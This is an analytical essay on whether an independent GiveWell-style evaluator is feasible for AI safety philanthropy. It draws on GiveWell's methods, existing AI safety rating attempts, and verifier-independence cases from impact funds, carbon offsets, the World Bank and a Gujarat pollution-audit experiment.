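Donors to AI safety can hardly check on their own whether a fellowship placed 75% of its alumni, or whether a research plan will lead to safer AI in five steps. Donors to global health have the same trouble with claims about malaria or dirty water, and many rely on GiveWell to check them. Whether anyone could do that job for AI safety depends on how much of GiveWell's method needs the kind of evidence that exists only in health.

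### From trials to a cost per life

GiveWell looks first for programmes that researchers have studied rigorously, ideally more than once, and then for charities that deliver them well. For each grant it builds a model, outlined in its *How we work, #1* (2023), that combines the cost of reaching one person, the harm that person would otherwise suffer and how far the programme reduces that harm. GiveWell then adjusts the result for differences between the trials and the place where the programme would run, and for people who would have got the same help anyway.

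Suppose a charity spends $1 million giving vitamin supplements to a million young children. Without the supplements, 4 in 1,000 of these children would die within the year. In trials the supplements cut deaths by 12%, but children are better nourished now, so the researchers lower the estimated effect to 8%. They also find that a quarter of the children would have got the supplements elsewhere.

1,000,000 × 0.75 × 0.004 × 0.08 = 240 deaths averted

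That is about $4,200 per life. If half the children would have got the supplement anyway and the effect is only 4%, the same money averts 80 deaths, at $12,500 each. GiveWell estimates that its top charities' average cost per life saved was around $4,500 in 2022–2024, but it calls such estimates very uncertain and uses them mainly to find large differences between programmes.

New evidence can change which programmes meet an evaluator's standard. For several years GiveWell recommended little funding for water treatment. In 2020, the economist Michael Kremer and his team shared a pooled analysis of trial results on deaths that showed a larger effect than GiveWell had been using, according to GiveWell's *How we work, #3* (2023).

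GiveWell publishes its models, its reasoning and its doubts, except for what charities tell it in confidence. It recommends a few charities rather than trying to grade them all, and it warns readers not to treat the absence of a recommendation as criticism.

Donors to GiveWell's operations pay for all this. GiveWell takes no fees from the charities and no share of the donations it directs to them, so a charity can't buy a good review. No single donor may supply more than 20% of its operating budget. In 2024 it spent about $21 million on operations and directed roughly $397 million, or about five cents for each dollar directed, according to Giving What We Can's profile *GiveWell*. The cap doesn't apply to the money GiveWell directs. GiveWell hopes to grant $500 million or more in 2026, and up to about a third of that may come from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which has committed $175 million.

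### Looking back at past grants

GiveWell also checks its own forecasts in reviews it calls lookbacks. Two or three years after a grant, it compares what it expected with what it now thinks happened. It published the first two in July 2025.

One of GiveWell's reviews of its past grants covered New Incentives, a charity that gives small cash payments to caregivers in northern Nigeria who bring their children for vaccination. GiveWell had expected its initial $17 million grant to avert about 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900, according to *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*. Each child enrolled cost about $20 instead of $40, because the charity found savings and spread its office costs over more children as it grew. Part of the gain was luck, because the Nigerian currency lost value and each donated dollar paid for more.

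The figure of 7,900 lives saved is an estimate. GiveWell had records of enrolment and costs, but for the effect on deaths it relied on older evidence, including a past trial of the programme. The lookback is therefore good evidence that the programme was cheaper than expected, but much weaker evidence of how many lives it saved.

In the 9 July version of its lookback, GiveWell estimated that the $120 million it had directed to New Incentives had averted or would avert about 27,000 deaths. Twelve days later it found an error in its cost per death averted and raised the estimate to about 45,000. It also decided that its headline had been misleading, because the charity had not yet spent all of the $120 million, and rewrote the review around the first $17 million. The error had understated the impact of GiveWell's own grants by 40%, so an evaluator can make a large mistake even when it makes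 its own work look worse.

Fortify Health also did better than forecast. It works with Indian flour mills to add iron, folic acid and vitamin B12 to wheat flour, which helps prevent anaemia. When GiveWell made a grant to it in 2021, it was unsure whether the programme could grow enough to be worth the money. GiveWell has since found that production grew 30-fold and that the charity reached more people than projected for much less than budgeted. Before renewing its support with $10 million over two years, GiveWell paid for a household survey in six cities to learn how much of the flour people ate and who in the household ate it, because production figures alone don't show this.

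A check can correct an estimate in either direction. A donor who discounted every claim to protect himself would have given Fortify Health too little. The other July 2025 review lowered the estimated number of deaths averted by a vitamin A programme in Nigeria from 2,200 to 450, because fewer children lacked the vitamin than GiveWell had thought and more would have got supplements without the programme.

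GiveWell came closest to measuring deaths in a review of mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Net campaigns had reached the provinces at different times, so researchers could compare children born just before a campaign with those born just after. The nets cut the risk of death by around a quarter, close to the forecast. The survey data already existed, so GiveWell could have done this analysis earlier, but its staff said they had lacked the time and that AI coding tools had made it more feasible.

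Including the chlorine dispensers, two grants did far better than forecast, two did far worse and one did about as expected. GiveWell chose which grants to review, so these five can't show how accurate its forecasts are overall. But these mixed results look more like honest forecasting than the public reports of impact funds do, where every fund that gave a numerical target had met it.

GiveWell also pays for information before it commits larger sums. In 2025 it made 18 grants, worth about $39 million, to inform later decisions, according to its *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact*. That is about 9% of the $418 million it granted that year. One of these grants paid for a large trial in Nigeria to test whether door-to-door delivery gets rehydration salts to more children with diarrhoea.

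### Attempts in AI safety

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025, Trazzi asked whether anyone had published estimates such as "donating $10 million to this group would cut extinction risk by 0.01% to 0.1%". Michael Dickens, another forum member, replied, "The simple answer is no." But several people had done part of this work.

A writer known as Larks published a yearly review of AI safety research and the organisations behind it to help donors decide where to give. The review contained no concrete measures of impact, and Larks stopped publishing it in 2021. That same year, the forecaster Nuño Sempere built rough cost-effectiveness models.

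GiveWiki instead used other donors' choices as evidence. It collected records of donations from 220 donors to 88 projects, nearly all of them at least partly about AI safety. It then scored each donor's track record and ranked projects by how much support they had from high-scoring donors. FAR AI, a research organisation, came first, but the top 22 projects scored between 186 and 213, so the ranking hardly separated them. GiveWiki's makers also acknowledged that the results mostly showed which projects the big grantmakers liked. The ranking therefore gave donors little independent check on those grantmakers' judgment.

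In 2025 a writer working with Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects, spent about 20 hours on a trial "GiveWell for AI safety". The writer sorted organisations by goal, focused on nonprofits working on safeguards for superintelligent systems, and found 13, six of which were publicly asking for donations. The trial stopped there because the writer was "pretty unsure" how to rank the six. Manifund later published a cost-effectiveness analysis of AI safety YouTube channels, but in April 2026 its founder, Austin Chen, told the forum that Manifund had no more such analyses planned.

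Longview Philanthropy does produce cost-effectiveness estimates. According to a staff member who replied to Trazzi, it advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. Its clients get the analysis, but smaller donors don't, and neither do outside experts who might find mistakes in it.

The newest attempt is grantmaking.ai, a website that Brooks (2026) describes in *We're building grantmaking.ai* as "Crunchbase meets GiveWell for AI safety" (Crunchbase is a database of start-up companies). Each organisation gets a public profile, and reviewers publish their picks with reasons. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the site began with a $1 million round of grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and set aside $100,000 of it for the best commenters to give away. Brooks acknowledged that the site could reward popularity and that public criticism could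 hurt people, and had not decided how to handle negative comments. If the site hid them, readers would see mostly endorsements.

FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, tried to estimate what extra money would change for 18 AI safety funding proposals. For each proposal, it chose a visible sign that outsiders valued the work enough to act on it. Its AI forecast the chance that this sign would appear by the end of 2028, with and without a donation. The table shows four of the results, from *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*.

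| Proposal | Sign of uptake | Full request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries outside the US back its campaign | $1,000,000 | 39% | 70% |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its projects' outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |
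| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Officials cite journalism it supported in two proceedings | $171,000 | 78% | 81% |

Tarbell is the most likely of the four to succeed, but a donation barely changes its chances. An ordinary track record can't distinguish a charity's chance of success from the difference a donation makes. By these forecasts, AI Safety Camp's chance of success rises by one percentage point for every $5,000 donated, and ControlAI's for every $32,000, though nobody has worked out how many parliamentarians' signatures are worth one adopted research project. The AI that made the forecasts didn't contact the applicants, and their accuracy won't be known until the end of 2028.

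### How much harder it is than global health

GiveWell can't observe the deaths it claims to prevent, and an AI safety evaluator would have the same problem with catastrophes. But GiveWell can rely on trials in which researchers counted deaths, so it only needs to find out how many people a programme reached and how closely their situation resembles the trial. An AI safety evaluator couldn't do this, because nobody can run a trial on AI catastrophe.

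The missing evidence leaves room for huge disagreements. Suppose two experts assess the same $10 million research grant. One puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and thinks that 20% of this risk comes from the problem the group studies. The same expert sees a 10% chance that the group's technique will work, a 30% chance that companies will adopt it, and a 20% chance that nobody else would have found it. Multiplying these gives a risk reduction of 0.012 percentage points. The other expert's figures, in the same order, are 20%, 30%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which give 0.24 points, or 20 times as much. Neither set is absurd, and no existing data would settle which is closer. By contrast, GiveWell's estimate for vitamin A was wrong by a factor of five, but new surveys corrected it.

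Dickens made the same objection in reply to Trazzi, yet thought people should attempt more of these estimates. They are less unreliable for comparing AI safety groups with one another than for comparing those groups with malaria charities, because when two groups work on the same problem, the first two numbers multiply both results equally and cancel out. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested in the same thread that an evaluator state a set of assumptions and estimate what a donation does if they hold.

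GiveWell has also made grants without a trial to rely on. It paid Results for Development, a nonprofit, to help Tanzania's government keep its clinics stocked with amoxicillin, which treats pneumonia. The share of clinics with the drug rose from about 50% in 2017 to 90% in 2022, but the government already wanted to improve supply, so some of the rise might have happened without the grant. To estimate how much, GiveWell tracked other medicines that the nonprofit had not worked on, whose supply also rose, but more slowly. Officials also told a GiveWell researcher that the nonprofit had rebuilt the government's model for predicting how much amoxicillin it would need. GiveWell thinks the grant probably worked, but isn't certain.

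An AI safety evaluator could copy much of this. It could ask engineers at AI companies whether a group's research had changed how they train or test models, and whether they adopted the group's methods faster than others. The answers would be evidence that companies use the methods, but not that using them makes a catastrophe less likely. Trials have shown what amoxicillin does for a child with pneumonia, but nobody has comparable evidence on how most safety techniques affect the risk of catastrophe.

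This is why nearer-term measures can mislead more badly in AI safety. The dispenser programme's user counts were wrong, but outsiders could show it with a census. Everyone agrees that companies train models on human ratings, but they dispute whether this does more good than harm, which a count of users can't settle. An evaluator who thinks such work is 60% likely to do 10 units of good and 40% likely to do 10 units of harm expects a gain of 2 units. A colleague who thinks good is only 45% likely expects a loss of 1 unit and would not fund it. Experts on water treatment have argued about how many lives it saves, but they rarely conclude that it does more harm than good.

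Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy after working at GiveWell, added in reply to Trazzi that AI moves too fast for GiveWell's kind of evidence. Zabel said that one of the malaria trials GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, whereas a line of AI research can go in and out of fashion in a few years. An organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. Such changes rule out long trials and make any published rating go out of date sooner. They are a weaker objection to simple follow-up, since even GiveWell's lookbacks wait only two or three years. Zabel also doubted that enough small and medium donors would use the ratings, but that has changed quickly. By April 2026 Brooks expected billions of dollars from new donors, many of them employees of AI companies.

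An evaluator would also need people to do the analysis. Chen wrote that few are good at it, and that publishing criticism in such a close-knit field takes a thick skin. People who know the field well tend to work in it. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page lists three reviewers for the $1 million round. One of them, Ryan Kidd, runs MATS, a large recipient of AI safety grants, and another co-founded Arb Research, the consultancy that AI Safety Camp commissioned. MATS staff have said they would like to fund a GiveWell for AI safety, but that the conflict of interest would be obvious.

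Health evaluators avoid much of this problem by dividing the work. The people who went door to door testing drinking water had to know how to run a survey, but they didn't need a view on malaria policy. Much of an AI safety evaluation could work the same way. Someone with no stake in the field can find out where a fellowship's alumni work, how many rejected applicants got similar jobs, or whether a company uses a tool. The specialist who audited the 17 talent programmes was new to AI safety. Insiders are needed only to judge whether those jobs and tools reduce risk, and several of them could publish separate judgements on the same facts.

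### The case for funding without strong evidence

Some funders would object even to an evaluator with plenty of good staff, because a donor who insists on evidence may miss the best opportunities. GiveWell admits that its demand for strong evidence can conflict with doing the most good. Coefficient Giving has built much of its approach, which it calls hits-based giving, on this point.

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, so it is also expected to prevent 500 on average. Coefficient Giving regards the two as equally good, and suspects that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does. Its examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine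 McCormick's funding of the work behind the contraceptive pill. Ideas with strong evidence and wide appeal have usually found funding already, so the neglected ones tend to look odd or unproven.

These examples are all remembered successes, so they don't show how many equally bold grants failed. The method also depends on getting small probabilities right. If the real chance in the second grant is 5%, it is worth half as much as the safe one. A funder would need a long record to notice the error. Over 40 such grants, it should expect four hits if the chance is 10% and two if it is 5%, but even at 10% it would get two or fewer about 22% of the time. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and says this can be a practical reason to prefer safer grants.

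Coefficient Giving checks even its high-risk grants. It says it won't fund a project if it can't tell what success would look like, and that staff forecast each grant's chances and track the results. It also names disappointments, such as advocacy for pandemic preparedness that won little of the government funding it sought. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to count the successes and offered $1,500 to whoever carried it out.

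Counting successes would be easier in some fields than in others. Coefficient Giving can point to its early support for the protein design laboratory of David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. The biggest success in AI safety would be preventing a disaster, but nobody could be sure which grant had prevented it or whether it would have happened otherwise. A funder can fairly ask the public to excuse many failures for the sake of a few successes, but the public may never be able to see the successes in AI safety.

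### Evaluations that only the funder can read

Most AI safety donors therefore have to trust the judgement of the big funders, mainly Coefficient Giving. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post on the same forum, says Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. The post cites more than a decade of experience and "special funder access to private information about grantees".

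Outsiders can see little of this. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, once wrote up most of its grants in depth but stopped doing so by default, as its *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* explains. It still wrote a brief summary of most grants from 2012 to mid-2025, but now there is usually only a database entry, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. It keeps a few grants out of the database because publicity could endanger grantees or spoil their work. In 2016 it also argued for caution about publishing because staff who expect to defend a grant in public may avoid good ones that are hard to explain.

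After the audit of talent programmes, forum members debated whether Coefficient Giving's unpublished evaluations of grantees such as MATS were enough. MATS staff thought these evaluations might be better than an independent study, because outsiders lack the detailed knowledge of research needed to judge a programme. One critic replied that a grantmaker's job is to choose the best grant available, which is different from measuring what a programme caused. The critic added that GiveWell also chooses grants but relies on specialists to do the measuring. MATS staff then agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better, but said such a team was hard to find.

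Coefficient Giving probably knows more about MATS than any outside evaluator could learn in a few months, and it has an interest in not wasting its money. But knowing a grantee well doesn't stop a funder from reading evidence hopefully, as happened when the dispenser figures were tripled. A funder that has backed a programme for years would also have to admit a mistake if it found that the programme did little. Coefficient Giving accepts outside judgement in global health, where it relies on GiveWell for the $175 million, although the two are closely connected because GiveWell incubated Open Philanthropy.

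The private evaluations also don't cover everything, because the funder is short of staff. In replies to the recruitment post, one of its grantmakers explained that a good organisation may still need money because it is waiting for a review, has grown since its last grant, or wants more than one funder. Other donors can't tell these cases from a rejection on the merits, and some take the absence of a Coefficient Giving grant as a bad sign, so even a one-line public reason would help them. A rejected applicant may not learn much more. When Open Philanthropy turned down the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, it wrote that the group's lobbying record wasn't strong enough but gave no figure or benchmark for what would have been.

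Publishing evaluations would also let other people find errors. The New Incentives mistake was in a published calculation, so anyone who had used the old figure could see that it had changed and why. If an unpublished evaluation of MATS counts publications that alumni would have written anyway, outsiders can't point out the error, and other programmes can't learn from the parts that are right. Some of the critics asked only for the analyses behind grants of $10 million or more, which would spare small grantees and take less staff time.

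Coefficient Giving could publish its forecasting record without naming any grantee. If staff gave 100 grant goals a 70% chance of success and grantees met 68, donors would have good reason to trust later 70% forecasts. If grantees met only 45, donors would know how much to lower those forecasts.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. If AI safety funders spent the same share on information as GiveWell does, they would spend about $93 million on finding out what works for every $1 billion in grants, more than four times what GiveWell spent on its entire operation in 2024. Some of the research they fund already produces such information. But an evaluator would have to hire from the same small pool of people that Coefficient Giving is struggling to recruit. According to the recruitment post, each grantmaker it fails to hire usually leaves tens of millions of dollars unspent for another year.

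## Who chooses and pays the verifier

Most people who check impact claims for a living are hired and paid by the organisations they check. A fund or project developer picks a verifier, agrees a price and later decides whether to hire the same firm again. GiveWell, by contrast, takes no fees from the charities it reviews, and the World Bank has a permanent evaluation office that answers to its Board of Directors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers tried assigning auditors to factories at random and paying them from a common pool.

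| Who makes the claim | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | What the verifier examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact funds | Usually the fund | The fund | How the fund manages its impact |
| Carbon offset developers | The developer | The developer | The tonnes of emissions the project claims to avoid |
| World Bank project staff | Nobody, since one office reviews every project | The World Bank Group | The staff's own report on the project |
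| Factories in the Gujarat experiment | Researchers, by lot | A central pool | Pollution at the factory |

### What "independently verified" means for a fund

The Operating Principles for Impact Management, or Impact Principles, are nine rules that impact investors have been able to sign up to since 2019. The first eight cover how an investor should manage impact, from setting goals to selling an investment responsibly. The ninth requires signatories to publish a yearly statement that their systems follow the rules, arrange regular independent verification, and publish its conclusions.

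Under *Principle 9*, guidance from the Impact Principles secretariat (hosted by GIIN), the verifier confirms that the investor's system matches the rules, but isn't expected to verify the quality of the system, the measurement data or the results the investor reports.

The secretariat reviewed 166 signatories' statements in 2024 and found that 74% used consultancies or ratings firms that specialise in impact or ESG, 18% used auditing firms and 6% used their own internal audit departments. Only 64% named the verifier, although all signatories are supposed to under the guidance. The guidance bars anyone who built the investor's system or wrote its yearly statement from verifying it. The investor can still choose and pay the verifier, and signatories that use an auditing firm typically pick one that already does other work for them. Such a firm could lose much more than the verification fee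 if it upsets the client.

BlueMark's *Verifier Statement* (2026) is a typical product of this system. BlueMark specialises in these verifications, and its report *Making the Mark VI* draws on 208 of them. ImpactConnect, an investment programme that reports each year to Germany's development ministry, hired BlueMark to check $300.2 million of its assets. In April 2026 BlueMark rated it "Advanced", the top rating, on five of the eight principles and "High", the next rating, on the other three.

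One "Advanced" rating was for establishing the manager's own contribution to impact, which is close to additionality. BlueMark gave it because ImpactConnect describes how it intends to work with the companies it finances, reports yearly on its contribution, and has had an outside evaluation of additionality. BlueMark didn't report what that evaluation found. It also rated ImpactConnect's monitoring "Advanced" because the team updates an impact score for each investment every year, but it published none of the scores, so readers can't tell whether the results were good.

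According to the footnotes, BlueMark did not verify the impacts achieved, relied on ImpactConnect's information being accurate and complete, and did not check the $300.2 million figure. It did interview staff and test selected transactions to see whether staff had applied the system. If BlueMark had reviewed the job-training charity in the same way, it would have looked for a written goal, a procedure for phoning graduates and a plan for bad years. The charity could have earned an "Advanced" for all three while reporting that 83% of its trainees were in work, when the true figure was 70%.

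ImpactConnect alone could decide whether to publish the ratings BlueMark gave it. It published them, along with BlueMark's suggestions, such as reviewing data on unintended harm more systematically. Other clients may be less open, and if those with poor ratings tend to withhold them, the published ratings will make the field look better than it is, as can happen with published trials.

Auditing firms word their conclusions more cautiously. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's arm for private business, asked EY to verify its systems in 2025. EY concluded in its *Independent verifier's assurance report on the alignment of IFC's impact management systems* that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a departure from the principles. This is limited assurance, which is substantially weaker than the "reasonable assurance" accountants can also give. EY's work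 did not cover IFC's results or the effectiveness of its way of measuring them. The report gives the assets covered as $117.8 million, presumably an error for billions given IFC's size.

Checking a fund's systems is still useful. A verifier can notice that a fund never sets targets, and without targets the fund can't find out whether it is falling short. BlueMark doesn't hide the limits of its work, but an investor who sees "independently verified" next to a figure for jobs created could easily think that someone had counted the jobs.

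### Auditors hired by the seller

Carbon offset auditors check how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a project has kept out of the air or removed from it. Each carbon credit stands for one tonne, and a company can buy credits to set against its own emissions. Project developers hire an auditor from a list approved by a registry and then sell the verified credits, according to the climate news outlet Drilled. The largest registry, Verra, earns fees based on the number of credits.

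Auditors can favour a client through many small judgements. Cynthia Giles, a former senior official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, counted over 100 judgements in a single audit, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). If just ten of those each favoured the client by 5%, the total would be 63% too high (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), yet the auditor could defend each one and never feel dishonest.

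Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, warned that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real reductions. They also looked at who had approved 95 Verra projects that earlier research had found to be seriously overstated. The projects had been through 305 audits involving 21 of the 33 auditors on Verra's list, so they concluded that the problem went beyond a few bad firms. They blame fear of losing clients and a mostly unconscious habit of reading ambiguous evidence in the client's favour.

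The figure of 21 out of 33 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The 305 audits come to about nine per auditor, so a careful but busy firm could easily have approved at least one bad project. Verra replied in *Beyond the Headlines* that four auditors had done most of the faulty validations, and that it had suspended four over 37 rice-growing projects. It added that the 95 projects were under 4% of those it had registered, but that share leaves out any overstated projects that nobody had investigated. Giles and Coglianese accept that their sample isn't representative, so neither side has a failure rate for the whole market.

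Verra also defends the payment system. The party that wants a certificate pays for the audit in finance and food safety too, and Verra asks, "Who else would?" It argues that the developer and auditor have to negotiate the price because projects differ so much.

The auditors' trade association gave a more awkward defence in *Caveat emptor*, quoted by REDD-Monitor. The association argued that auditors check whether a project has followed the registry's rules, and that the integrity of the credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator". Buyers had heard for years that auditors guaranteed the tonnes claimed. As with ImpactConnect, the verifier had promised less than the buyer was likely to assume.

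Auditors in this market also have to judge additionality, meaning whether a project depends on credit sales to go ahead. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) cites large wind and hydropower projects in China that auditors accepted as additional. Many already had state-backed finance and support from renewable energy mandates, and later analysis found that they would probably have gone ahead anyway. An impact fund's verifier would face the same difficulty if asked to check results.

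The offset market can't show whether auditors would give better answers if someone other than the developer paid them. Developers choose and pay all the auditors, so there is no comparison group, and some of the questions may be too hard for any auditor to answer.

### An office that marks every project again

When a World Bank project ends, the staff responsible write a completion report and rate the outcome on a six-point scale from "highly satisfactory" to "highly unsatisfactory". The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) then reviews the report, interviews the last team leader and gives its own rating on the same criteria. IEG reviewed 307 projects this way in the 2025 financial year, according to its *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025). It reviews every completion report, so a team can't choose a lenient reviewer or leave out its worst project.

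Anyone can download IEG's ratings from its *World Bank Project Ratings* page, whereas BlueMark's clients choose whether to release theirs. IEG requested $50.0 million for the 2027 financial year in its *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan*, though its share of the World Bank Group's administrative budget was only 0.91% in 2026.

The weak point is that IEG does these reviews at a desk, mostly from evidence that the project's staff put together. IEG's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024) reports that 84% of projects that closed in the 2023 financial year were rated at least moderately satisfactory, up from 68% ten years earlier. But IEG also judged the monitoring of more than a third of projects "modest" or "negligible", and a reviewer can't get a reliable result from poor data. The 84% may also fall as IEG reviews more of the projects, because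 those it reviews soon after they close tend to score higher than those it reviews later.

IEG used to carry out fuller evaluations of some individual projects. It did 33 in the 2022 financial year and six in 2025, and has since replaced them with field studies of small groups of projects. A desk reviewer of the chlorine dispenser grant would have seen a programme that had met its targets.

It is hard to judge the arrangement by how often IEG marks projects down. The gap between staff and IEG ratings could be small because staff are honest or because they have learned what IEG will accept, and it could shrink if reviewers became more lenient. In *Evaluation Scope and Evidence Base*, an evaluation of the Bank's own reporting, IEG found that staff approached these reports with a "compliance mindset" and that candour suffered. It partly blamed an excessive focus on ratings, which its own reviews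 encourage.

Ratings may also be a poor guide to what projects achieve. In *Minding the Gap*, Goldemberg, Jordan and Kenyon (2025) used machine learning to code thousands of pages of project documents. They found that a project's adaptation to its country predicted development outcomes better than donors' ratings did. The gap between ratings and impact was largest for big projects in countries with weak institutions. They found some evidence that the text of the reviews predicts outcomes even where the ratings don't. A funder that copies the system should therefore publish the reasons as well as the ratings.

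A large AI safety grantmaker could set up such an office fairly easily. The grantmaker's staff would rate each finished grant, then two or three evaluators who answered to its board would rate the grant again and publish the results. The evaluators could read confidential files that outsiders would not see, and no grantee could choose or pay them. But they would still work for the organisation that approved the grants. They would also need the time and authority to phone a fellowship's alumni themselves, or they would be rating the fellowship's own account of its success.

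### Auditors drawn by lot

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor each year and send the report to the state's pollution regulator. Private auditors must visit three times a year, can't audit the same factory for more than three years running, and can lose their certificates for false reports. But owners and auditors told researchers that factories could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, when a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000.

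In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years in 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors.

For the 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees (about $1,000) per audit from a central pool, whatever they reported. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots. The auditors knew these backchecks might happen. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and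 the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

At the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked a sample of factories that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors' readings were 29 percentage points more likely to show compliance than the backchecks were. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. The new system cut the 29-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

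Some auditors worked under both systems (15 of the 34 in the second year). They reported higher pollution at factories assigned to them by lot than at factories that had hired them. The researchers also compared each auditor's readings with the backchecks, a more direct test of honesty. The difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Still, the results suggest that an auditor's honesty depends a good deal on who the client is.

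Laziness can't explain the false readings either. Auditors reported them most often for the pollutants that the regulator cited factories for most often, and they understated water pollution by more than air pollution, even though water is cheaper to test.

Duflo and colleagues explain the auditors' behaviour with a model that resembles the condition G > p × L for when overstating pays. Let q be the chance that the regulator discovers a false report, V the future business the auditor would then lose, and E the extra business that comes from being known as lenient. The least a factory must add to the fee to buy a false report is

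q × V − E

Suppose V is 200,000 rupees and E is 15,000. If q is 2%, a false report costs 11,000 rupees less than an honest one (4,000 − 15,000 = −11,000), which fits the cheap reports sold in Gujarat. If q rises to 20%, a false report costs the factory 25,000 rupees more than an honest one, and under the new system the factory did not control the auditor's fee. A bonus for accuracy raises the price of a false report further, because an auditor who is caught also loses the bonus.

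Factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.165 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For organic waste in water, a reduction of that size would be about 33 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191, and the legal limit was 30.

But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 points, from 57%, and that could be due to chance. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in under 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% where it was more than ten times the limit. Owners seem to have cleaned up when they expected an honest report to cost them more than the cleanup.

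The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much random assignment, the pool or the backchecks each contributed. After allowing for trends, auditors' readings rose further when the accuracy bonus began, but every assigned auditor became eligible at the same time. The share of readings they reported as compliant also rose, whereas more honest auditors would be expected to report a smaller share as compliant. The evidence for the bonus is therefore weaker than the evidence for the package.

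The central pool is one answer to Verra's question about who else would pay. Verra's point about prices is harder to answer. Forests and cookstoves differ more than textile factories do, so a flat fee would tempt auditors to skimp on the difficult projects. Duflo and colleagues add that changing auditors every year may not suit large companies whose accounts take a long time to understand. They suggest assigning an auditor for perhaps five years, which would still stop the client from replacing a strict one. Transparency International U.S. has called for random assignment of offset auditors from a qualified pool.

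### A pool for AI safety

AI safety funders could each pay a small share of their grants into a pool, whose managers would pick an evaluator at random for each grantee and pay a fixed fee. The grantee would list every result it claims, such as 45 fellows in AI safety jobs or six companies using its software. The evaluator would choose which results to check, since a grantee would offer its best cases, and would confirm each one with someone other than the grantee. To confirm a job, the evaluator could ask the former fellow and the employer. To confirm that a company uses the software, the evaluator could ask an engineer what the company uses it for and what it used before. A second evaluator would then repeat a fifth of the checks without seeing the first results.

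A small sample is enough to expose a badly inflated list. If a share f of the claims is false and the evaluator checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 20% and the evaluator checks ten claims, the chance of finding at least one false claim is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. On a list of only 45 claims, the chance is about 92%, because each true claim the evaluator crosses off raises the share of false claims among those left.

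| Share of claims that are false | 10 checks | 20 checks | 30 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 96% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |

Ten checks are too few to measure how inflated a list is. If two fail, the true share of false claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. If none fails, it could still be as high as 26%. A funder could use ten checks as a screen and have the evaluator check the whole list if two or more fail.

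The second evaluator's checks reveal more when they are combined across grantees. Suppose one evaluator checks ten claims at each of ten organisations and wrongly approves one claim in ten out of friendliness or haste. If the second evaluator repeated 20 of those 100 checks, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake. The results from a single organisation would not show a pattern, but a year of the first evaluator's work probably would.

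If each check takes half a day and costs $500, ten checks at each of the 17 talent programmes would cost $85,000, and repeating a fifth of them would bring the total to $102,000. That is only about 0.15% of the $70 million or more in funding that the programmes' auditor counted. Some alumni would refuse to take part or have jobs they can't discuss. The evaluator should report these alumni as unconfirmed, because a programme that could drop them from the sample might also find reasons to drop the failures.

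Backchecks work best on questions where two evaluators should get the same answer. Evaluators will nearly always agree on whether someone works at a company, but they may often disagree on whether that person's job is AI safety work, since a model evaluation team can serve both safety and sales. If they earned a bonus for matching each other on that second question, they would learn to guess the common view. The pool could pay for accuracy on employers, dates and job descriptions, and publish disagreements about what counts as safety without penalising anyone.

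### When evaluators know the grantees

The Gujarat researchers had 42 auditors to draw on in the first year, and a factory had little to offer an auditor except more audits. In a field as small as AI safety, a random draw would often select somebody with a connection to the grantee. Suppose the pool has 12 evaluators, each of whom has worked with, studied at or applied to a third of the grantees. On average, one draw in three would produce a conflict. The managers could exclude evaluators with a connection, but for a large programme such as MATS that might leave only two of the 12, and the staff could guess who was coming.

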